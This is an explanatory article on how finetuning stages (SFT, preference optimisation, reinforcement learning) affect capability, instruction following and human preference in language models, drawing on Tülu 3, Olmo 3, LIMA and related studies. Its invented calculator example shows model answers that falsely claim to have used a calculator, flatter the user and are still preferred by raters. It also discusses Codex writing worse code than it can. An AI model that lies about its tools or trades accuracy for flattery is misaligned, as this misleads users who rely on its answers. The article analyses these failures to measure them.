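# Distinguishing capability gains from alignment to human preferences in finetuned language models

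## What finetuning does, and what its tests measure

Finetuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to make the model answer questions, follow instructions, write working code or refuse dangerous requests, rather than just continue a passage. A finetuned model may give answers that people like better without solving more problems than before, or it may solve more problems but ignore the format its user asked for. A single overall score often does not show which of these has happened.

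A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers feed it trillions of tokens from web pages, academic papers and computer code. They adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. After the question "What is the capital of Australia?" a base model may write "Canberra", or it may write four more quiz questions, because the web contains both kinds of page. All later training is called post-training.

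Post-training takes less time than base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training record of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base version of their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days to train, and post-training took about nine. The boundary between the two phases is blurry, though. Late in base training, the Olmo developers mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so a recent base model may already have been trained on a good deal of finetuning material.

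### The stages of post-training

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The developers first trained the base model GPT-3 on example answers. They then built a second model to score answers as human labellers would, and used reinforcement learning to raise the first model's scores. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues added a last stage in which a program checks whether an answer is right.

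**Supervised finetuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example answers. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a description of open training software, gives the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_i is the i-th of the n tokens in the example answer, and y_{<i} is the tokens before it. θ is the model's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to the token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11.

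This formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so training pushes the model toward a mistaken example answer just as strongly as toward a correct one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that SFT is limited by its examples, and that a model imitating a stronger model's solutions may pick up behaviour it would never have produced alone. A lower loss does not guarantee better answers. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, yet further passes still raised human preference ratings.

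**Preference optimisation** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual mathematics. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

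The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good answer y is as a reply to x. Only the difference between two rewards matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, r_φ with parameters φ, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

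The first term is the average reward (𝔼 means average) when prompts x come from a collection D and the model writes the answers y. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from p_ref, a frozen reference model that is normally the one that came out of SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_θ/p_ref) over the trained model's own answers, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, training could push the model toward strange answers on which the reward model's scores are wrong.

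The best solution to this problem has a simple form, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives a dull answer 20 times the probability of a brilliant one, the two become equally likely after training when the brilliant answer's reward is higher by β times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3β. An answer with practically no probability under the reference model needs an enormous reward advantage to become likely. Li and Liu therefore describe training under a strong penalty as mostly reweighting what the model could already produce.

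Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, rewrites the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the reference model, and the rejected one less likely.

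The name of a finetuning stage does not establish which kind of gain it produced. Olmo 3's reasoning models, for example, went through preference optimisation that was meant to improve capability. The developers took the preferred answer in each pair from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, without anyone comparing the two. Further SFT on the large model's answers had made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between the paired answers improved its results on several reasoning tests.

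**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** keeps the reward objective but replaces the reward model with a checking program. In Tülu 3, the program gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a school mathematics problem, it extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution. For a prompt with a formal requirement, such as a word count, it runs a short test. Ettinger and colleagues added coding tasks, for which the program runs the model's code against test cases. They also dropped the KL penalty, as was common by then.

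Their method scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so this kind of training can help only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Olmo 3's last stage also includes open-ended chat prompts, where another language model scores the answers between 0 and 1, so even in that stage part of the signal depends on subjective judgment.

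| Stage | Training signal | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | An example answer to reproduce | 939,344 prompts | 2,268,468 prompts |
| Preference optimisation | A better and a worse answer | 354,192 pairs | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | A mark for the model's own answer | 29,946 prompts | 104,869 prompts |

### Four things a test can measure

Suppose a user writes, "What is 17% of 2,350? Check it on a calculator and answer in at most 15 words." The model has no calculator. The correct result is 399.5. The four answers below and their votes are invented. The votes represent hurried readers who compared each answer with the other three but didn't do the calculation themselves.

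| Answer | Correct | Within 15 words | Comparisons won | Honest about the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "399.5. I confirmed it on a calculator." | Yes | Yes | 55% | No |
| B. "I have no calculator. By hand I get roughly 390." | No | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| C. "I can't use a calculator, but by hand 10% is 235 and 7% is 164.5, which makes 399.5 in all." | Yes | No | 50% | Yes |
| D. "Great question! I ran this through a calculator for you: 17% of 2,350 is 389.5. Happy to help with the rest of your budget!" | No | No | 75% | No |

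The first column of marks measures capability, and a program can fill it in by comparing numbers. The second measures obedience to an explicit instruction, which a program can check by counting words. The third measures alignment to human preferences, and it depends on who votes. Readers who did the sum would probably move answer D to last place. The last column measures aligned conduct, which covers honesty, harmlessness and faithfulness to what the user intends. It is the hardest to automate, because the text of answer A looks perfect and only someone who knows the model had no calculator can spot the lie.

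Real training runs pull these measures apart too. Lambert and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model after every stage:

| Test | What it measures | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Correct answers | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Correct answers | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | Obedience | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
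| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate from a model judge) | Being preferred | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Average of six safety tests | Part of aligned conduct | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Preference optimisation nearly tripled the win rate and helped with mathematics, but the programming score slipped and safety fell by six points. The average over the test suite rose at each stage, from 60.6 to 64.7 to 65.1, so the average alone would not have shown the losses. Conversely, when Olmo 3's developers extended the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps, the model's score on IFBench, another test of checkable constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

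### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually counting a tie as half a win. The judge may be a person or another language model. Comparing published figures requires checking how each one treats ties, since a model that is "equal or better in 58% of cases" may have won far fewer than half its comparisons outright. Judges also disagree with each other. In the human study in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), agreement between two crowd workers who saw the same pair of answers was 82%, with half credit when only one called a tie.

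A win rate describes one model against one opponent. To place many models on one scale, researchers fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, this time with one number per model instead of one per answer. The best-known source of votes is the platform that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced, where members of the public compare two models' answers and pick the better one. On the scale in general use, a model with a lead of Δ points has an expected score of

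$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A model with a 50-point lead is expected to win 57% of comparisons. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%, so a model that leads by 100 points still loses about one comparison in three. Reward modelling uses the same formula with different units, so 100 rating points correspond to a reward difference of about 0.58.

The zero of the rating scale is arbitrary. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which fits ratings to 1,795,852 comparisons, sets one old version of GPT-4 at 1,000. It counts a vote of "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the same as an ordinary tie. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a comparison in which both models fail affects the ratings in the same way as one in which both succeed.

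*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that such ratings assume that the sampled comparisons are representative and that strength is transitive. Under the second assumption, if A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two are never compared. But preferences can be circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 64% of an equal number of votes, the best fit gives all three the same rating, which hides the cycle.

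The Bradley-Terry model is even less clearly suited to scoring single answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that ranking chatbots closely resembles ranking sports teams, the model's original use, but that using it in reward models is less straightforward. A chatbot is compared with others thousands of times, while an answer in a training set may appear in only one comparison, so the reward model must estimate the answer's strength from its similarity to other answers.

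### "Cannot" and "does not"

When a model gives a bad answer, it may be unable to give a better one, or it may be able to but produce something else. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, was an early attempt to distinguish these cases by experiment. Chen and colleagues informally call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it, and incompetent if it lacks the ability. They used the quotation marks because they doubted that words like intent apply to such a model.

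Their appendix gives a stricter version. A model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and two further conditions hold:

- The model is capable of outputting A.
- It is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

The second condition does not apply to a model that has no way to work out what the user wants. A model counts as "capable" if the behaviour can be produced by rewording the prompt, finetuning on far less data than pretraining used, or using some other technique that draws on abilities the model already has. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the behaviour.

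Chen and colleagues then tested Codex. They wrote subtly faulty solutions to 30 programming problems, with mistakes such as a loop that runs one step too far. Before each new problem, they showed the model three worked examples, either all correct or all faulty. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between the two conditions grew with model size. Since the same model wrote better code after correct examples, a lack of skill could not fully explain the worse code. Codex continued the text in the style of the examples, as it had been trained to do in pretraining.

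Chen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument. Faulty examples may be so unusual that a prompt containing them makes the model really unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely, because public code is full of ordinary mistakes and the planted bugs were similar. That is a reasonable reply, but it is based on the training data, and the test results cannot confirm it. The team also assumed, without testing it, that a little finetuning would teach the model to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

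A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. Whether a model counts as having an ability also depends on the tester's budget of attempts. The largest Codex model solved 29% of the problems in OpenAI's HumanEval test with one sample per problem, and produced at least one correct solution for 72% with 100 samples. Li and Liu include the budget in their definitions. They count training as elicitation if it makes behaviour within practical reach more reliable, and as creation if it brings new behaviour within reach. Chen and colleagues hoped for tools to examine the inside of the network, because inputs and outputs alone may never settle the question.

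Their test for "capable" treats success after a small amount of finetuning as proof that the model already had the ability. By that definition, a small amount of finetuning can never create an ability, however much it raises scores, so the definition cannot be used to find out what finetuning adds.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues made a general claim about finetuning, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets almost all of its "knowledge and capabilities" from pretraining, and that alignment then shows it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", or how an assistant talks. They inferred that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

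To test this, the researchers finetuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform tone. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial products on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

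This is a striking result for 1,000 examples, and it supports the corollary for pleasant, useful-looking answers. But the hypothesis is about knowledge and capabilities, which a vote between two answers to an open-ended request measures only indirectly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) raise this objection in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* and break the hypothesis into three claims: all knowledge comes from pretraining, post-training mostly changes style and adds no new capabilities, and a small number of examples is enough to achieve everything finetuning can do for a task.

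In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) say that the hypothesis gives "knowledge" and "capabilities" no precise meaning, so its supporters and critics argue past each other. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to the model's weights. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information was already in the model. On some tasks, programs of about 151 kilobytes performed strongly. Base models could also reach high scores, but getting the most out of them typically took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing ability easier to reach. The researchers decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial.

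The claim about small numbers of examples is the easiest of the three to check. If it holds for capability as well as for style, a model's score on mathematics problems should level off after a few hundred or a thousand training examples of the same kind.

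## Llama 3 and Tülu 3: which abilities improve with finetuning data

Raghavendra and colleagues directly tested the claim about small numbers of examples. They finetuned base models from three families (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral) on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset held, and scored the results on tests with checkable answers. Every run started again from the base model. The researchers avoided models that had already gone through post-training, because their developers had probably trained them on similar tasks.

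| Skill | Finetuning examples available | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,500 from GSM8K's training set | GSM8K |
| Multi-step questions | 2,700 from SubQA | 100 SubQA questions kept out of training |
| Coding | 10,000 from StarCoder Self-Align | HumanEval+ (HumanEval with stricter checks) |
| Instruction following | 5,000 from Conifer, or 15,000 from Dolly | IFEval |

A multi-step question requires the model to use one fact to find another. One example asks for the government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, so the model has to identify Shirley Temple before it can answer "Chief of Protocol".

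### A power law for finetuning data

Scores rose with more data on every task, and the researchers fitted them with a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

P is the score in percent and D is the number of finetuning examples. The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each model and task. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^{1/b}, so a larger b means a smaller benefit. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the published constants imply these scores:

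| Skill | b | Effect of ten times the data | Fitted score at 100 examples | Fitted score with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | +35% | 36 | 62 |
| Multi-step questions | 7.77 | +34% | 21 | 32 |
| Coding | 23.43 | +10% | 33 | 40 |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 11.90 | +21% | 46 | 64 |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 21.12 | +12% | 38 | 49 |

The claim that a small number of finetuning examples is enough fails for mathematics, where the score rises from 48% with 1,000 examples to 62% with 7,500. Coding is much closer to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, since 10,000 examples add only about four points over 1,000.

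Instruction following depended heavily on the choice of finetuning examples. Conifer's prompts, like IFEval's, are full of explicit requirements, while Dolly contains ordinary requests, such as how to start running. On the fitted curves, 5,000 Conifer examples improve instruction following far more than 15,000 Dolly examples do. The trend was smoother for mathematics, multi-step questions and coding than for instruction following, which the researchers call subjective, an odd label given that a program scores IFEval.

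The evidence for the upward trend is stronger than the evidence for the formula. Each curve fits two constants to only a handful of scores. When b is above 20, a power law is almost the same as a straight line against the logarithm of D. For coding, such a line between the fitted values at 100 and 10,000 examples lands within 0.2 points of the curve at 1,000, and no test of this size could detect that difference. Raghavendra and colleagues also give two fits for the same Llama 3 model on Conifer, with b at 11.9 in one and 13.5 in the other. They also changed the batch size, the number of examples the model processes between updates, as the datasets grew. They had noticed that batch size mattered a lot when data were scarce, so the curves do not fully isolate the effect of the data.

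The mathematics curve can't continue upward like this for long, because the fit would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. The SFT mix that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3 contained about 334,000 mathematics examples, and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% on GSM8K after training on it. The comparison isn't exact, because they started from the slightly newer Llama 3.1 and used a much broader mix.

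Larger models scored higher at every amount of finetuning data. On the fitted curves, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rises from 53% to 86% on GSM8K between 100 and 7,500 examples, and the 8-billion-parameter model rises from 34% to 62%. The larger model gained more points, but its score grew less in proportion. The researchers describe larger models as improving at an increasing rate, which is true only when the number of examples is plotted on a logarithmic axis, because each additional thousand examples raised scores less than the previous thousand.

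### A thousand chat examples against a thousand task examples

The study's most useful experiment compares accuracy with preference. The researchers finetuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and separate copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K mathematics or SubQA's multi-step questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the chat model's answers with the task model's, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study.

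| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the chat model | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy of the task model | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the chat model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Judge preferred neither | 14.2% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the model that solved three times as many problems won almost none of the comparisons. The three printed shares add up to 98.84%, so either one of them is wrong or some comparisons are missing. If the task model's share is wrong, it should be 1.4%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

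If the judge saw the same answers that the accuracy test scored, it must sometimes have chosen a wrong chat answer over a right one, rather than just picking the nicer of two wrong answers. The task model got 46.5% of the problems right and the chat model 14.7%, so only the task model was right on at least 31.8% of them. Even if every "neither" verdict, every missing comparison and every win for the task model fell on those problems, the judge would still have chosen a wrong chat answer over a right one on about 16% of the whole test.

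Style is the likely reason. In this experiment, each GSM8K training answer is a series of sub-questions, each followed by two asterisks and a one-line calculation, with four hash marks before the final number. A model trained on these answers writes the same way, whereas LIMA's examples teach a model to write like a helpful assistant. Rewriting both sets of answers in one style and judging them again would test this explanation, but Raghavendra and colleagues did not do so.

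On the multi-step questions, the model that the judge preferred was also the more accurate one when scored against the answer key. This test has only 100 questions, so the accuracy gap is 15 questions. It is unclear why the judge did so much better here. Even with the same judge and the same base model, the higher win rate can go to the more accurate model on one task and the less accurate model on another.

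The accuracy figures also have a weakness: the chat model was never trained on GSM8K's answer format, so the scoring program may have marked some of its correct answers wrong.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the extra examples improved, the researchers collected wrong answers from Llama 3 models finetuned on 0, 100 or 1,000 examples or the full dataset. For mathematics, GPT-4o checked whether each wrong answer followed the required format and whether its arithmetic and reasoning were correct, using a separate prompt for each check. For multi-step questions, it checked only format and reasoning. An answer could fail more than one check.

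Most format errors disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full dataset. This is good evidence that finetuning improved more than style, because format errors had stopped falling and so cannot explain the later drop in total errors.

The researchers support this with correlations, but these are much weaker evidence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning errors track total errors with an r² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 in multi-step questions (r² is 1 when two quantities move together perfectly). The r² for format errors is also high, at 0.93 and 0.83, even though they are supposed to matter little after the first hundred examples. With only four levels of training, almost any two quantities that both fall will correlate strongly. In addition, GPT-4o looked for reasoning errors only among wrong answers, so the correlation largely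 compares a total with its own main component.

Raghavendra and colleagues leave open whether the model reasoned better or only learned to apply reasoning it already had. Experiments that sample many answers to each problem test this more directly.

### Can finetuning add knowledge?

The study's last experiment tested the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining. The researchers wrote *Facts100*, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. Each event has a direct question, such as who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a version finetuned on multi-step questions about older facts. Then they supplied the new facts, either by finetuning or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

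| How the model got the new facts | Base model: direct | Base model: two-step | Finetuned model: direct | Finetuned model: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Finetuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Event included in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Finetuning on the events added knowledge, at least in a limited sense. The high scores on direct questions mostly reflect memorisation, because the models were trained on those questions. They had not seen the two-step questions, and the base model's score on these rose from 12 to 37.

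When the prompt describes the event, the model only has to use that information, not recall it. In this setting, the finetuned model scored 71 on two-step questions and the base model scored 34. A control model finetuned on LIMA's chat examples scored 48. General practice in answering questions therefore explains part of the improvement, but practice in working through steps seems to have contributed more.

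The first row is harder to explain. Finetuning raised the share of direct questions the model answered about events it had supposedly never encountered by 24 points, to 32%, although the finetuning data contained nothing about those events. Some of the events, or strong clues to them, may have been in the pretraining data after all, or the base model may have failed to give usable answers to questions it could have answered.

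### Training on the test task

In the mathematics and multi-step experiments, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Llama 3's pretraining data could have included GSM8K's test questions, so the researchers also ran their mathematics models on GSM1k, a newer test of the same kind, and found a similar trend. That makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but GSM1k still consists of short school word problems, the same kind the models had been finetuned on.

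Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this kind of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test data means the model sees the actual questions, which is widely regarded as cheating. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the test to choose training data, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

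Researchers tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then finetuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. This eliminated the newer models' advantage. The older models gained the most, and some that had scored at chance level improved by more than ten points.

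Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the effect deliberately. They finetuned copies of the older models on task data, which created a gap of similar size between the copies and the originals, then closed it by finetuning both groups. In another experiment, they rewrote two tests as multiple-choice questions in MMLU's style. Newer models had shown no special advantage on the original tests but did on the rewritten ones. Part of an MMLU score evidently reflects how well a model handles multiple-choice questions.

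The rise on GSM8K is still a gain in capability, because the finetuned models solve more of these problems. But a GSM8K score alone cannot show how far the gain extends to other kinds of mathematics. The comparison between chat and task examples is also a little unfair, since only one of the two models was trained on problems like those in the test.

The same findings are hard to reconcile with the superficial alignment hypothesis, though. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that putting models on an equal footing generally takes a significant amount of finetuning. If a few hundred examples could bring out everything a base model can do, much less finetuning would be enough.

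### What each stage raised in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Commercial and open assistants go through several kinds of training on mixed data, so a curve for one task at a time is only part of the picture. Besides the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tested two larger versions after each stage. Each cell below gives the score after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR:

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
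|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
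| PopQA (short factual questions) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |

DPO added around 20 points to the win rate at every size, as expected of a method that trains on preferences. It also added about ten points on MATH for the smallest model and nine for the middle one, even though the preference pairs came from a model judge's general ratings of helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. At 405 billion parameters, however, MATH fell by 3.5 points after DPO while the win rate rose by 19.

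Lambert and colleagues give the smallest model's MMLU score after SFT as 65.9 in their main comparison but 62.1 in their discussion of SFT data, so DPO added either 2.8 or 6.6 points.

PopQA scores hardly changed after SFT, as one would expect if facts come mainly from pretraining. But post-training affects how many of those facts the model gives in its answers. Meta's finetuned version of the same 8-billion-parameter base model scored 20.2, nine points below Tülu 3. The Tülu developers attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to format failures and repetitive output.

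RLVR raised scores on the tests it targeted, and it was designed to train on the same tasks as those tests. Its mathematics prompts came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and were laid out with worked examples, as in the tests. Its instruction prompts used IFEval's list of constraint types. The developers chose the final 8-billion-parameter model from several saved versions by its results on MATH and IFEval. Some runs had reached 89.4% on GSM8K or 84.8% on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other measures.

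Tülu 3's programming scores on HumanEval are also hard to interpret because they are pass@10 scores, which count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 86.2 to 83.9 after DPO. The model may have become worse at programming, or its ten attempts may have become more alike, which would lower pass@10 even if a typical single attempt were as good as before.

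Results from Olmo 3 suggest that the DPO stage still helps when reinforcement learning follows it. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and DPO. Both improved, but the DPO version consistently performed better. The SFT-only version nearly caught up on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which the DPO version was hard to improve.

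### What each dataset raised

The clearest evidence on data comes from removal experiments, in which Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model several times, leaving out one part of the data mix each time. The mix includes WildChat, which consists of real conversations between users and chatbots. It also includes "persona" data, which are synthetic problems in mathematics, programming and instruction following that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of invented people.

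| SFT data | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without mathematics | 64.1 | 23.5 | 86.0 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Without persona data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 32.6 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |

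Removing each dataset mainly reduced the skill it trained. Without the conversations, the win rate fell by two fifths, while mathematics scores barely changed. Without the persona data, constraint following dropped by 19 points and the win rate rose slightly. Capability, constraint following and preference can therefore change separately within a single training recipe.

Small differences in the table are less reliable. Changing only the random seed moved the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by up to 0.3 points, and scores on individual tests can vary more than the average. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K fell without the persona data, but their figures show a slight rise. The persona data also had only a modest benefit for programming, raising HumanEval by 1.7 points. Replacing the whole mix had a much larger effect. Llama models trained on the older Tülu 2 data scored 66.9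 on HumanEval, compared with 86.2 for those trained on the Tülu 3 mix, which contains over 140,000 programming examples. The two mixes differ in more than their programming data, so the gain can't be attributed to that data alone.

In the mathematics row, a model trained on none of the 334,000 mathematics examples still solved 64.1% of GSM8K, surprisingly far above the 46.5% that Llama 3 8B reached after finetuning on 1,000 GSM8K examples in the earlier study. The test conditions probably explain much of this gap, since Lambert and colleagues put eight worked solutions in the prompt and Raghavendra and colleagues gave none. Worked solutions in the prompt can supply much of what finetuning seems to teach in a test without them.

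The base model mattered more than any one dataset. With the same SFT mix, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH, while Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which Alibaba pretrained on extra mathematics, scored 56.4. That 25-point gap is three times the gain from the mathematics finetuning data.

Preference data had different effects from SFT data. Lambert and colleagues made synthetic preference pairs for mathematics, programming and instruction following, but only the instruction-following pairs improved scores on the test they targeted. The mathematics and programming pairs slightly lowered the average score.

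The researchers made the instruction pairs by having GPT-4o rewrite a prompt to relax one requirement. They then used the answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer to the original, so the chosen and rejected answers differed on the exact point that IFEval checks. They don't explain why the other pairs failed, but one possible reason is that a judge's general preference between two solutions gives little information about which line of the working is wrong.

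The number of distinct prompts also mattered. Average performance hardly changed when the developers expanded a preference dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing the same prompts with different answers, but adding pairs with new prompts did help.

Olmo 3's developers kept much of this recipe but changed the proportions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused their post-training data, lists 136,833 examples of precise instruction following, up from 29,980 in Tülu 3's SFT data, and three times as many WildChat conversations. Four of Tülu 3's mathematics sets carry over almost unchanged. The counts show where the developers saw room for improvement, but don't measure how much each addition helped.

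### Measuring coding in late 2026

HumanEval tests whether a model can write single short functions. Developers now usually ask models to change large existing programs, and for some time the standard test of this was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the model's change solves the problem without breaking anything else, so the benchmark appears to measure only capability.

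In February 2026 the company that created it gave it up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so correct solutions failed if they named the function differently.
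- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never requested.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the test. If they are practically impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published result was already 80.9%.

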